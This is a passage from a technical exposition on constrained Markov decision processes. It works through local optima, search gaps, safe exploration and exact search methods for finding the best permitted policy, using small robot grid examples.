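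- **Plan 2.** It is never late. Acting boldly causes a disturbance of 1.2 in B and 0.2 in A, and neither room leads to the other.

If the robot acts boldly with probability $p$ in A and $q$ in B, the worst-case lateness is $f = 1 - \tfrac12 q - \tfrac12 pq$ and the worst-case disturbance is $h = 0.6q + 0.1p$. With a multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian method tries to minimise

$$f + h = 1 + 0.1p + 0.1q - 0.5pq.$$

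The careful policy, $p = q = 0$, scores 1. Every small change makes the score worse, so the method stops there, although acting boldly in both rooms scores 0.7. Acting boldly in B helps under plan 1 and does harm under plan 2, and these effects almost cancel near the careful policy. If plan 1 applied to both signals, the robot's trips from A to B would also cause disturbance, and careful behaviour would be the true optimum.

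Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2024 that such traps exist for every discount factor $\gamma$, even with just two models and every state a possible start state. The trapped policy's score is worse than the best policy's by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this gap is about 1.7, and each total cost is at most 10. The trap can occur even when the multiplier is correct.

They proposed to avoid the sum by using the epigraph form. The designer sets a target $b_0$ for the objective, in addition to the limit $b_1$ on the constraint, and looks for the lowest target that some policy can meet. For each target, the method minimises

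$$\max\{\,f - b_0,\; h - b_1\,\}.$$

If the minimum is above zero, the target is too low and the method raises it. Otherwise, the method lowers it. Either way, the range of possible targets halves. Each policy step uses only the gradient of the larger of the two terms, so the gradients of the objective and the constraint don't cancel.

In the example, let the limit on disturbance be 0.7 and the target for lateness 0. The method starts from the careful policy, where lateness is the larger term. Following its gradient makes the robot act more boldly, first in B and then in A. The method ends with bold action in both rooms, which meets both requirements.

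This does not work in general, although the 2024 paper claimed that it did. The paper's proof replaced a set of gradients with all their weighted averages, which can change the answer. Its erratum gives a simple example. If one player picks $y = -1$ or $y = 1$ to minimise $xy$, and an opponent then picks $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ to maximise it, the result is 1. The result drops to 0 if the first player may also pick $y = 0$, the average of $-1$ and $1$.

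*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions, two models and no separate constraint. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Yet the second policy is a strict local minimum. The changes that would lower the cost under one model conflict with those that would lower it under the other, and selecting the worse model at each step doesn't resolve the conflict. A gradient method that starts there with a small enough step size $\eta$ never changes any action probability by more than $3\eta$.

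They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities of each action can vary independently of the others. Deciding whether a permitted policy exists is NP-hard too. The epigraph form is still a correct restatement of the problem, and the search over targets works if some other method solves the minimisation for each target, but gradient steps can't reliably solve it.

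With a single known model, the epigraph form avoids bad local optima. Kitamura and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that minimising the worst of several costs has no bad local optima if the transition probabilities are fixed and every state is a possible start state. Their bound on the number of steps needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ and contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. The bound therefore shows that the method converges but gives no realistic estimate of how long it takes.

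The epigraph method performs better in experiments than its theory guarantees. The 2024 paper tested it on randomly generated problems with five constraints, under both known and uncertain transition probabilities. The epigraph method quickly found a permitted policy with a low cost in every setting, while the Lagrangian method found no permitted policy in some.

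## When is the policy found far from the best permitted one?

Algorithms that switch actions and algorithms that follow gradients can both stop at a policy worse than the best permitted one. The theorem of Makarova and Abbas does not bound how much worse, and no bound could hold for all models. The loss depends on the shape of the prohibition, the policies the agent can represent and where the search begins. Bounds exist for some cases, but they require assumptions that a prohibition can violate.

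### Why no general bound exists

On the six-state grid, the goal $s_3$ pays 20 per step. Let it pay $R$ instead. The calculations below are new, but they use the same transition probabilities as before. With the threshold at 0.3 and $R$ above 3.6, the best permitted deterministic policy still goes east, then south, then west, and its value is

$$V(s_0) = 14.64 + 3.204\,R.$$

The policy where the reported run stopped never reaches $s_3$, so its value is 26.03 for any $R$. It remains a single-switch local optimum because each single change fails for the same reason as before. The search gap is therefore $3.204R - 11.39$, which grows without limit as $R$ increases.

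The repaired algorithm tests each new policy as a whole from the start state. It escapes this local optimum, but when the threshold is 0.15 it can stop at another, worth $14.64 + 3.204R$, while the best permitted policy is worth $5.77 + 7.2R$.

| $R$ | Gap at the local optimum, threshold 0.3 | Gap for the repaired algorithm, threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.68 | 71.06 |
| 100 | 308.97 | 390.77 |
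| 1,000 | 3,192.22 | 3,987.52 |

In the last column, the algorithm always achieves more than 44% of the best permitted value. Other cases have no such guarantee. Suppose that, at the two doorways beside the bathroom, a quick move gains 1 at the first doorway and $G$ at the second. A search that checks the first doorway first stops with a gain of 1, although the rule allows a gain of $G$.

The only bound on the gap that always holds is trivial. If every reward lies between 0 and $R$, every value lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap can't exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is $10R$, and for large $R$ the gaps in the table are 32% and 40% of it.

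Small changes to a model can create or remove a local optimum. In PRISM's grid file, going south from the start leads to $s_4$ with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. With that probability, switching to south from the policy with value 26.03 would reach $s_2$ half the time, which the 0.3 rule allows, and would raise the value to 102.26.

### Better policies on the far side of worse or forbidden ones

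A step-by-step search can reach the best permitted policy only through a chain of permitted policies, each better than the last. On the grid with the threshold at 0.15, the robot had to change three actions together to escape the local optimum, but the number can be much larger.

Suppose a robot passes ten doorways, where a quick move gains 1 at a risk of 0.01, and then reaches a shortcut that gains 100 at a risk of 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1. If the search considers the doorways first, it accepts all ten quick moves, which together carry a risk of 0.096. The shortcut is then forbidden until the robot gives up every quick move, since the shortcut and even one quick move together carry a risk of 0.109. Giving up quick moves without taking the shortcut only loses value, so the search stops at a gain of 10. Reaching the gain of 100 requires changes in eleven states at once, so even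 a search that tried every combination of up to ten changes would find nothing better.

### Safety tests stricter than the prohibition

Some algorithms replace a rule about whole runs with a test in each state, which is easier to apply. If the test rejects some permitted policies, the algorithm may miss the best permitted policy even when it searches perfectly. On the six-state grid, requiring a probability of 0.3 from every state the robot can reach leaves 26.03 as the highest value for any $R$. The stricter test therefore accounts for the whole gap in the first column of the table.

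Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, use such a test for budgets on expected cost. Their agent learns an ordinary estimate of the cost still to come and a backward estimate of the cost it has probably incurred in reaching its present state. In every state, the two estimates together must stay within the budget. Satija and colleagues prove that this satisfies the original constraint, and that each round of their algorithm leaves the value at least as high from every state.

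The test is stricter than the budget because runs under the limit can't offset runs over it. Suppose a robot may cause one unit of disturbance a day on average. On one day in ten a visitor blocks the hall, and cleaning around the visitor causes 3 units of disturbance and earns a reward of 50. Always doing this causes 0.3 units a day on average, well within the budget. But when the hall is blocked, the expected total is 3, so the test rejects the action and the robot loses an average reward of 5 a day. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their final policy may be worse than the best permitted one, and they leave the size of the gap to future work.

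Their safety guarantee also limits how far the policy may move in one update. For an episode of $T$ steps, the action probabilities in a state may shift by at most

$$\frac{\text{budget} - \text{current expected cost}}{2\,T^2 \times \text{highest cost per step}}.$$

With 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, a budget of 10 and a current cost of 5, an update can shift the policy by at most 0.00025. This limit approaches zero as the cost approaches the budget. An agent that obeys it may therefore stop near the boundary, even though the best permitted policy is often elsewhere on the boundary. Satija and colleagues also analyse larger updates, but these can break the constraint.

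### Safe regions that are not connected

An agent might also not know in advance which policies are safe. If it must never try an unsafe one, it can only move outward from policies it already knows to be safe, and there may be a better region it can't reach this way.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a parameter, such as a setting of a robot's controller, to maximise a measured performance that must never fall below a threshold. It assumes a limit on how fast performance can change with the parameter, so if a setting performs well above the threshold, its neighbours must be safe too. Within the region proven safe, the algorithm tests settings that might be the best and settings whose results might extend the region. Because measurements are noisy, it uses confidence intervals, and its safety guarantee holds with high probability.

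An illustration with exact measurements shows where this stops. Let the setting $x$ run from 0 to 10, let performance below 0 be unsafe, and let performance change by at most 1 per unit of $x$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2 - |x-2| & \text{for } x \le 5,\\ x - 6 & \text{for } x > 5.\end{cases}$$

The agent begins at $x=1$, where performance is 1, so every setting from 0 to 2 must be safe. It then measures 2 at $x=2$, which proves that settings up to 4 are safe. At $x=4$ performance is 0, so the proven safe region can't grow further. The agent settles on $x=2$, where performance is 2. The best setting is $x=10$, where performance is 4, but the unsafe settings between 4 and 6 separate it from the proven region. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best setting that the agent can reach through settings it has proved safe. If the range of $x$ extended to 100 with the same slope, the agent would still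 stop at 2 and miss a performance of 94.

Baumann and colleagues designed GoSafe (2021) to jump across such gaps. The agent briefly tries a setting outside the proven region and monitors the robot's state. It also learns which states a known safe controller can recover from. If the robot is about to leave those states, the safe controller takes over. If the trial ends without a takeover, the agent counts the setting as safe and explores outward from it. In the illustration, one successful trial at $x=10$ would prove that everything from 6 to 10 is safe. Baumann and colleagues give conditions under which GoSafe finds the global optimum, and they tested it on hardware. GoSafe becomes impractical when the robot's state has many dimensions, so Sukhija and colleagues developed GoSafeOpt, which they demonstrated on a robot arm.

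Both methods work only if a controller can intervene before a violation occurs. An arm that swings too far usually gives enough warning for the controller to stop it, but a home-care robot gives none before it hands over the wrong medication, so trying that action would itself be a violation.

If the agent already knows its model, separate safe regions are less of a problem. A linear program over occupancy measures searches without trying out policies along the way, and a budget on expected cost keeps the set of permitted occupancy measures connected.

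### Policy classes that are too small

An agent can only find policies that it can represent. If none of these is good, even a perfect search among them returns a poor policy. The designer sees the same low value as after a failed search, but the loss isn't strictly a search gap, because the agent can't represent a better policy.

The example of the two doorways shows how much the class of policy can matter. A quick move gains 1 at the first doorway and 5 at the second. It carries a risk of 0.06 at each, and the total risk may not exceed 0.1. The table gives the highest permitted gain for four classes.

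| What the robot can do | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Choose separately at each doorway | 5 | 5.71 |
| Only follow one rule for both doorways | 0 | 5.13 |

A deterministic robot that can't tell the doorways apart must hurry at both or at neither. The rule forbids hurrying at both, so the robot hurries at neither and gains nothing, however valuable the second quick move is. If it may randomise, it can hurry at each doorway with probability 0.855 and recover most of the loss.

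A ban on randomising is harmful mainly when the threshold is just above what a good deterministic policy achieves. On the grid, the policy worth 149.77 reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.2. If the designer raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.21, the best deterministic policy without memory is worth only 78.71, while an agent allowed to choose randomly between two policies still gets 148.2. Like the search gap, the loss from the ban grows with the reward $R$ at $s_3$. At the original threshold of 0.3, the loss is about $3.1R - 6.3$, or 55.6 for $R=20$.

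The ban also removes gradual ways out of a local optimum. If the robot with ten doorways and a shortcut could randomise, it could give up one quick move, losing 1 in utility, and take the shortcut one time in ten, gaining 10. Its total risk would stay at 0.096. By repeating such exchanges, it would come to take the shortcut more and more often, whereas a deterministic robot has to make all eleven changes at once.

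### Unlucky starting points

Makarova and Abbas note that the outcome of their algorithm depends on the initial policy and the structure of the model. This grid is small enough to follow the repaired algorithm from every possible initial policy. With the threshold at 0.15, ten of the sixteen deterministic policies are permitted. If the algorithm visits the states in numerical order, four of the ten lead to the best permitted value of 149.77 and the other six lead to 78.71. If it visits them in reverse order, only two lead to 149.77, and both already go south at the start state.

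Starting with the most compliant policy doesn't determine the result, because five policies reach $s_2$ with certainty from the start state. In numerical order, two of them lead to the best policy and three to the trap. The two successful ones would also reach $s_2$ with certainty from $s_4$ and $s_5$, which a robot following them might never visit. A designer who chooses the initial policy to maximise compliance from every state, not just the start, would therefore pick one of these two. This helps on the grid but isn't guaranteed to work in general.

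Even without a prohibition, a gradient method can stall far from the best policy because of where it starts. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of four actions leads towards the reward. If the agent takes that action with probability below $\tfrac14$ everywhere, it almost never reaches the reward, so small changes to its policy barely change the value. For long chains, the size of the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, while the value falls short of the best by about $(H+1)/8$ or more. With $H = 1{,}000$, the shortfall is at least 125, but the gradient is below $10^{-119}$, so an algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop immediately.

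### Safe agents that do almost nothing

Agents trained under constraints sometimes learn to be safe by avoiding their task. One cause is that costs can arrive before rewards. Suppose a robot earns 100 for breakfast if it makes three correct moves in a row, and the first move always disturbs the person at a cost of 1. It makes the moves with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, a gradient method tries to maximise

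$$100\,p_1p_2p_3 - p_1.$$

Making all three moves scores 99. But if all the probabilities start at 0.05, the score changes with $p_1$ at a rate of $100 \times 0.05^2 - 1 = -0.75$. The method therefore lowers $p_1$, and it raises $p_2$ and $p_3$ too slowly to make this rate positive before $p_1$ reaches zero. The robot then never sets out, so changing $p_2$ or $p_3$ no longer affects the score.

If the budget allows the disturbance, a primal-dual method will lower the multiplier while the robot stands idle, and setting out will eventually become better than standing idle again. Recovery may still take a very long time, because most agents use a softmax, which turns adjustable scores into action probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient for an action's score is proportional to the probability of that action. If training has pushed the probability of setting out down to one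 in a million, the gradient that would raise it again is tiny too.

Yang and colleagues attribute another kind of over-caution to methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization, which enforce the full constraint from the start of training. A random initial policy usually breaks the constraint and needs many updates before it complies. When such a method finds no permitted policy near the current one, it ignores the reward and only reduces the constraint violation until the constraint holds. Yang and colleagues say this makes behaviour overly conservative and training inefficient. Their argument is about how the methods work, and a slow start need not lead to a poor final policy.

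In two experiments described earlier, the policy was still far from the best permitted one when training ended. The constrained walker of Tessler and colleagues earned less than a fifth as much as a walker that was trained without a penalty and still stayed within the torque limit, so the shortfall seems to have come from the search and not from the prohibition. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with the larger penalty never learned to earn any reward. These experiments date from 2017 and 2018, and neither establishes how common such failures are.

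### Bounds for agents with no prohibition

For an agent without a prohibition, Agarwal and colleagues turn a small gradient into a bound on the loss. Let $w_*(s)$ be the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in state $s$ when it begins in $s_0$. During training, the agent begins in each state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$. Let $G(\pi)$ be the highest rate at which the average value can rise as the agent's action probabilities start to move towards those of any other policy. Then

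$$V_*(s_0) - V_\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\max_s \frac{w_*(s)}{\mu(s)}\;G(\pi).$$

The loss is a sum over states of the gain from taking the best policy's action, weighted by how often the best policy visits each state. The gradient combines the possible gains similarly, but weights them by how often the current policy visits each state. The ratio in the middle, called the distribution mismatch coefficient, converts one weighting into the other. If its largest value comes from a state where the best policy spends 20% of its time and training begins 1% of the time, the coefficient is 20. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $G(\pi) = 0.01$, the loss is then at most 2.

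If training always begins in $s_0$ and the best policy visits any other state, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In the chain, the gradient is tiny while the loss is large, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the proof.

The coefficient also affects how long training takes. Suppose a model is the size of the grid, with two actions per state, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and training begins in each state equally often. The bound for ordinary gradient steps guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 after about 2.5 trillion steps. The bound for the natural policy gradient, which doesn't contain the coefficient, guarantees the same loss after 2,000. Both figures assume exact gradients, but an agent that learns from experience still has to find the valuable states before it can estimate what its actions are worth.

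Scherrer and Geist (2014), in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, extend the guarantee to restricted classes of policies. The class must be convex, which means that if it contains two policies, it also contains every policy that mixes their action probabilities state by state. Suppose no such mixture raises the average value at a rate above $\epsilon$. Then

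$$V_*(s_0) - V_\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\max_s \frac{w_*(s)}{\mu(s)}\left(\frac{E}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon\right).$$

The term $E$ measures how poorly the class can imitate one-step improvements on its own policies. For each policy in the class, the shortfall is the gap between the best one-step improvement on it and the closest imitation in the class, averaged over the states the original policy visits. $E$ is the largest such shortfall, and it is zero if the class contains every deterministic policy. With a coefficient of 5, a discount factor of 0.9, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $E = 0.002$, the loss is at most 1.5. With $E = 0.02$ the bound rises to 10.5, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since no value can then exceed 10.

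Convexity is a strong assumption, and Scherrer and Geist point out that two common policy designs violate it. One adds Gaussian noise to a chosen action, which breaks convexity because a mixture of two Gaussians is generally not Gaussian. The other is a softmax with scores that are linear in a few features. They consider finding a useful convex parameterisation an open problem. Their own solution is to build the policy as a mixture, adding one new policy each round. This slightly generalises an older method, Conservative Policy Iteration.

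*Policy Search* (Scherrer and Geist, 2013), an earlier version of the work, advises on where training should begin. Ideally the agent would begin in each state as often as the best policy visits it, which would reduce the coefficient to 1. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, but a designer may already have an acceptable controller. If training begins in the states that controller visits, in the same proportions, the same bound holds with a coefficient of 1 when the learned policy is compared with the controller. A local optimum can then be only slightly worse than the controller, provided $E$ and $\epsilon$ are small.

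### What a prohibition does to these bounds

The inequality of Agarwal and colleagues remains true under a prohibition, but a constrained algorithm no longer makes the inequality's right-hand side small. This is because the algorithm stops when no permitted change helps, while $G(\pi)$ also includes gains from forbidden changes. For example, at the trap on the grid with the threshold at 0.15, $G(\pi)$ includes the large gain from going south at the start, a move the rule forbids for a deterministic robot.

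A prohibition can also make the set of permitted policies non-convex. Suppose one policy always goes to the kitchen and causes no harm there, but would cause harm in the hall. A second policy does the same with the rooms swapped. Neither ever causes harm. If the robot mixes their action probabilities equally in every state, it goes to each room half the time and causes harm on half of all visits. A rule that limits the probability of harm to 0.1 permits both policies but forbids the mixture, so the guarantee of Scherrer and Geist doesn't apply.

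Spreading out the starting states makes the mismatch coefficient finite, but a prohibition makes this risky too. It does no harm when nothing is prohibited, because one policy is then best from every start. But a prohibition can make the best policy depend on the start, as Haviv's example showed. Suppose a quick move gains 5 at the first doorway and 4 at the second, and the rule allows a deterministic robot only one quick move. From the real start, the robot should hurry at the first doorway. If half of its training runs begin at the second, hurrying at the first gains 2.5 on average and hurrying at the second gains 4, so training favours the wrong doorway.

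A similar bound does survive for budgets on expected cost if the agent may randomise and can adjust its action probabilities separately in each state. It follows from the argument for hidden convexity. Let $\pi$ be a permitted policy that visits every state, and let $\pi_*$ now be the best permitted policy. When the agent begins to mix the two occupancy measures, its action probabilities in state $s$ move towards those of $\pi_*$ at a speed of $w_*(s)/w_\pi(s)$, where $w_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in $s$. The value rises at a rate equal to the whole search gap, and every policy along the way is permitted. Slowing this movement down until no state's speed exceeds 1 divides the rate by the largest ratio. If no permitted movement at such speeds raises the value at a rate above $g$, it follows that

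$$\text{search gap} \;\le\; \max_s \frac{w_*(s)}{w_\pi(s)}\; g.$$

The mismatch between the states the two policies visit therefore limits the loss here too. A permitted policy that rarely visits the states the best one visits often can look almost locally optimal and still be far from the best. The bound requires one known set of transition probabilities, and in the robust problems that Kitamura and colleagues studied, even an exact local optimum can be much worse than the best permitted policy.

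## How can a search escape a local optimum, and how can the remaining loss be bounded?

A search can leave a local optimum by making random moves, restarting elsewhere or changing several actions at once. None of these methods shows whether the final policy is the best permitted one. To judge that, a designer needs an upper limit on the utility any permitted policy could achieve, which is often much easier to compute than the best policy itself.

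### Random exploration

Makarova and Abbas add randomness to their algorithm. In each state, with probability $\epsilon$, it picks a random action that passes the test. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest $Q$. If $\epsilon$ is positive, the algorithm switches to the new policy even when this lowers the value, because a worse policy may lead to a better one.

They tried rates $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1, with a hundred runs at each, and counted how many runs ended at the best permitted policy. For the rule about reaching a state, rates between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best. For the rule about avoiding the hazard on the six-state grid, fewer runs succeeded at every rate, with a maximum of 42 out of 100 at $\epsilon = 0.4$.

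The text discusses the first result under the six-state grid, but a figure caption names the four-state model. The grid seems more likely, because Makarova and Abbas say they used exploration only there, and the algorithm found the best policy on the four-state model without it.

For the hazard rule, even 42 out of 100 is a poor result, since a greedy search with the repaired test succeeds from every permitted start. In the paper's printed example of a successful run, the robot starts with the policy worth about 149.7. Switching to south at $s_1$ lowers the value slightly, and then switching to west at $s_4$ raises it to 168.42. In the opposite order, both changes raise the value, so the robot didn't need exploration to reach 168.42.

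A high rate $\epsilon$ of random picks prevents convergence because the algorithm stops only after a full sweep in which no action changes. Suppose the policy is already the best one and two actions pass the test in each of $n$ states. A random pick then changes the action half the time, so a sweep leaves the policy unchanged with probability $(1-\epsilon/2)^n$.

| $\epsilon$ | 4 states with a choice | 100 states with a choice |
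|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 1 | 0.06 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |

The rates that worked on the grid would therefore be far too high for a larger model. At $\epsilon = 1$ every sweep draws a new random policy, and if a run happens to stop, nothing makes it likely to stop at a good policy. Makarova and Abbas mention varying $\epsilon$ as a possibility. If $\epsilon$ falls to zero during the run, the last phase is an ordinary greedy search, which stops.

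An even simpler method is to record the best permitted policy seen so far and return it when time runs out. The algorithm as printed returns whichever policy it holds at the end. With a record, the agent can explore freely without losing a good policy, even if its current policy never settles.

### Why the guarantee amounts to brute force

Makarova and Abbas state that with any positive $\epsilon$ the algorithm eventually visits a globally best policy with probability 1. They add that this is of little practical use, since it is hardly better than brute force.

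The guarantee requires that permitted changes in one state at a time can lead from any permitted policy to the best one. The following argument, which is not in the paper, shows that this is always possible with the repaired test and a single rule $P_{\ge\lambda}(\Phi\ U\ \Psi)$. From any permitted policy, the agent can change one state at a time to raise compliance until it is as high as possible from every state, without ever lowering compliance from the start state. A path of the same kind leads from the best permitted policy to a policy with maximum compliance, and the agent can follow it backwards. To get from the first maximum-compliance policy to the second, the agent adopts the second policy's choices one state at a time, starting with the states from which that policy can reach the target in the fewest steps. This order keeps compliance at its maximum throughout.

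With two rules, the permitted policies may not all be connected by single switches. Suppose the robot is equally likely to find the person in the bedroom or the study, and it must make breakfast at least half the time and tidy at least half the time. It can tidy when she is in the bedroom and make breakfast when she is in the study, or do the reverse. Changing only one of the two actions breaks a rule, so exploration by single permitted switches cannot get from one policy to the other.

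Even where a path exists, the agent may take a very long time to find it. The earlier robot with ten doorways and a shortcut gets stuck when it hurries at every doorway. To escape, it must pick the careful move at all ten in the same sweep and then take the shortcut. With $\epsilon = 0.4$ it picks each careful move with probability 0.2, so this happens about once in 12 million sweeps. A program could check all 2,048 policies in far less time.

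### Restarts and larger changes

The alternatives differ in what they guarantee and how much computation they need.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | None after a fixed number of runs | One full search per start |
| Changing up to $k$ states together | No permitted change in $k$ or fewer states improves the policy | Combinations grow roughly as the $k$-th power of the number of states |
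| Recording the best permitted policy | The result is as good as any permitted policy seen | One comparison per new policy |
| Exact iterative search | Best permitted deterministic policy | At worst, as many rounds as there are policies |
| Mixed-integer program | The same, with a bound on the loss if it stops early | At worst, exponential time |

Restarts work well when many starting points lead to the best policy. On the grid with the threshold at 0.15 and the states visited in numerical order, four of the ten permitted starts succeed. Ten random starts therefore all miss the best policy with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But the robot with the shortcut has 1,025 permitted policies, and if the search considers the doorways first, only the policy that already takes the shortcut leads to the gain of 100.

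For this robot, starting every run from the careful policy and shuffling the order of the states works much better. A run finds the shortcut whenever it considers the shortcut before any doorway, which happens in one run out of eleven. With 49 runs, the chance that at least one finds the shortcut is above 99%.

Changing the actions in two states at once lets the search exchange one use of the allowance for another. At the two doorways beside the bathroom, the robot can then swap the quick move that gains 1 for the one that gains 5. Changing pairs would also let the run that stopped at 26.03 continue improving. But escaping the local optimum at 78.71 takes three simultaneous changes, and reaching the shortcut takes eleven. A model with 100 states and five actions in each has 400 single changes, 79,200 pairs and over 10 million triples, and testing each one requires solving a set of linear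 equations.

### An upper bound from a multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier, which gradient methods use to guide training, can also bound the loss from a search of any kind. Let $x_\pi$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ complies from the start state, and let $\mu \ge 0$ be a reward per unit of compliance. Define

$$D(\mu) = \max_\pi \big[\,V_\pi(s_0) + \mu\,(x_\pi - \lambda)\,\big],$$

where the maximum covers forbidden policies as well as permitted ones. As with a budget on cost, $D(\mu)$ is never below the best permitted value, even if $\mu$ is badly chosen. If a search returns a permitted policy $\hat\pi$, then

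$$\text{search gap} \le D(\mu) - V_{\hat\pi}(s_0).$$

The figures below are new calculations from the sixteen policies on the grid, with the threshold at 0.3. At $\mu = 0$ the bound is the best unconstrained value, 168.42. To improve it, take that policy, which reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.05, and the policy worth 26.03, which always reaches $s_2$. They score equally at

$$\mu = \frac{168.42 - 26.03}{1 - 0.05} \approx 149.9.$$

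At this multiplier the policy worth 149.77 scores highest, and the bound falls to 134.8. Repeating the step with the policies worth 149.77 and 26.03 gives $\mu \approx 154.7$ and a bound of 134.3. The permitted lottery between these two policies has a value equal to this bound, so no other multiplier gives a lower one.

The same steps with a threshold of 0.15 lead to $\mu \approx 130.2$ and a bound of 156.3.

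| Threshold | Value of the policy found | Bound on the search gap | True search gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26.03 | 108.3 | 52.7 |
| 0.3 | 78.71 | 55.6 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 78.71 | 77.6 | 71.1 |
| 0.15 | 149.77 | 6.5 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.15, a designer could conclude from the bound that 149.77 is within about 4% of the best permitted value and that 78.71 might be only half of it. At 0.3, 78.71 is the best permitted value, but the designer couldn't establish that from the bound. The remaining gap of 55.6 is the loss from the ban on randomising, and no multiplier can remove it because the bound also covers randomised policies.

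The bound also gives a minimum for how much of the loss is due to the prohibition rather than the search. The policy worth 26.03 earns 142.4 less than the best unconstrained policy, which is worth about 168.4. Since no permitted policy earns more than 134.3, at least 34.1 of this loss is due to the prohibition.

### Computing the bound without listing policies

In a larger model, a program must find the maximum in $D(\mu)$ some other way. An ordinary local search may return a value below the true maximum, and the result would then not be a bound. Dynamic programming normally finds the maximum exactly, but here the reward is discounted and compliance is not. Feinberg and Shwartz study such combinations in *Mixed Criteria*, and no single standard objective can express them. For sums of rewards with different discount factors, *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994)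 shows that policies based on the state alone may not come close to the best value.

A program can get round this by letting the policy depend on time. The maximum over a wider class of policies is at least as high, so the bound remains valid. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best unconstrained value of a state and $P_{\max}(s)$ the highest compliance from it, where the state records whether the run has already succeeded or failed. Choose a number of steps $T$, set

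$$W_T(s) = \gamma^T V^*(s) + \mu P_{\max}(s),$$

and work backwards with

$$W_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\gamma^t R(s) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,W_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

Then $W_0(s_0) - \mu\lambda$ is an upper bound for every $T$. The last step overestimates because it lets the agent pursue reward and compliance with two policies at once. This error is at most $\gamma^T$ times the highest value of any state. On the grid, that limit is less than 0.01 for $T = 100$. The upper bound is still 134.3, because a robot that can take time into account gains nothing at that multiplier.

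Widening the class can make the bound much looser. Suppose the robot that earns reward only in the living room must choose once between leaving for the kitchen immediately and staying forever. Its best permitted value is then 1, and the lowest bound is 1.9, at $\mu = 9$. If the robot can count steps, the bound rises to 10.

### Searches that end with a proof

Once the designer has an upper bound, a systematic search can close the gap. Hong and Williams published one such method in 2023, which Schmalz and Trevizan describe in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. The method handles tasks that end at a goal, with limits on expected costs. It first finds the multipliers that give the best bound, recording the best permitted policy it finds along the way. It then lists policies in order of their score under these multipliers. Every later policy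 scores lower, so the method can stop as soon as the next score is no better than the value of the recorded policy.

How long this takes depends on how tight the bound is. On the grid with the threshold at 0.15, the method goes through six policies before the score drops to 141.1, below the 149.77 it has already found. With the threshold at 0.3, twelve policies score above the best permitted one, and the method must check all sixteen before it can stop.

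*An exact iterative search algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Chang, 2014) stays closer to policy iteration. Its algorithm produces a sequence of permitted policies, each at least as good as the last, and converges to the best permitted deterministic policy. In rounds that involve a permitted policy, it solves an ordinary MDP that covers a whole set of policies. The current policy is always at least as good as every permitted policy in the sets covered so far. The benefit depends on the size of these sets. With the threshold at 0.3, for example, the permitted policies on the grid are exactly those that go east at the start, so a single MDP could cover them all. At worst, the algorithm needs as many rounds as there are policies, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

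Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, instead turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. It restricts the occupancy measure $y$ with the same kind of 0-or-1 variables $\Delta(s,a)$ as the program of Kalagarla and colleagues:

$$\sum_a \Delta(s,a) \le 1, \qquad y(s,a) \le M\,\Delta(s,a).$$

Dolgov and Durfee also allow the reward and the constraints to have different discount factors.

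The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any number of visits the best policy makes. With a discount factor of 0.9, total discounted visits never exceed 10, so $M = 10$ is enough. Without discounting, as in a PCTL rule, the number can be very large. Schmalz and Trevizan prove that a deterministic policy that always reaches the goal takes an action at most $p^{-n}$ times on average, where $p$ is the smallest transition probability and $n$ is the number of states outside the goal. Some models reach this limit, which is 10,000 when $p = 0.1$ and $n = 4$. If $M is too small, the program may exclude the best policy. If $M$ is very large, rounding errors may let the policy occasionally take a second action in the same state. Many solvers make $M$ unnecessary by accepting a direct constraint that at most one variable in a set may be non-zero.

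Solvers typically work by branch and bound. They fix some of the choices, compute an upper bound for each case and discard any case whose bound is below the best permitted value found so far. On the grid with the threshold at 0.3, splitting the problem on the first action is enough. If the robot goes east, the best policy has value 78.71 and is permitted. If it goes south, it reaches $s_2$ with probability at most 0.2, so no such policy is permitted. This proves that 78.71 is the best permitted value, which the multiplier alone could not do. A solver that stops early can still report its best permitted policy and the highest remaining bound.

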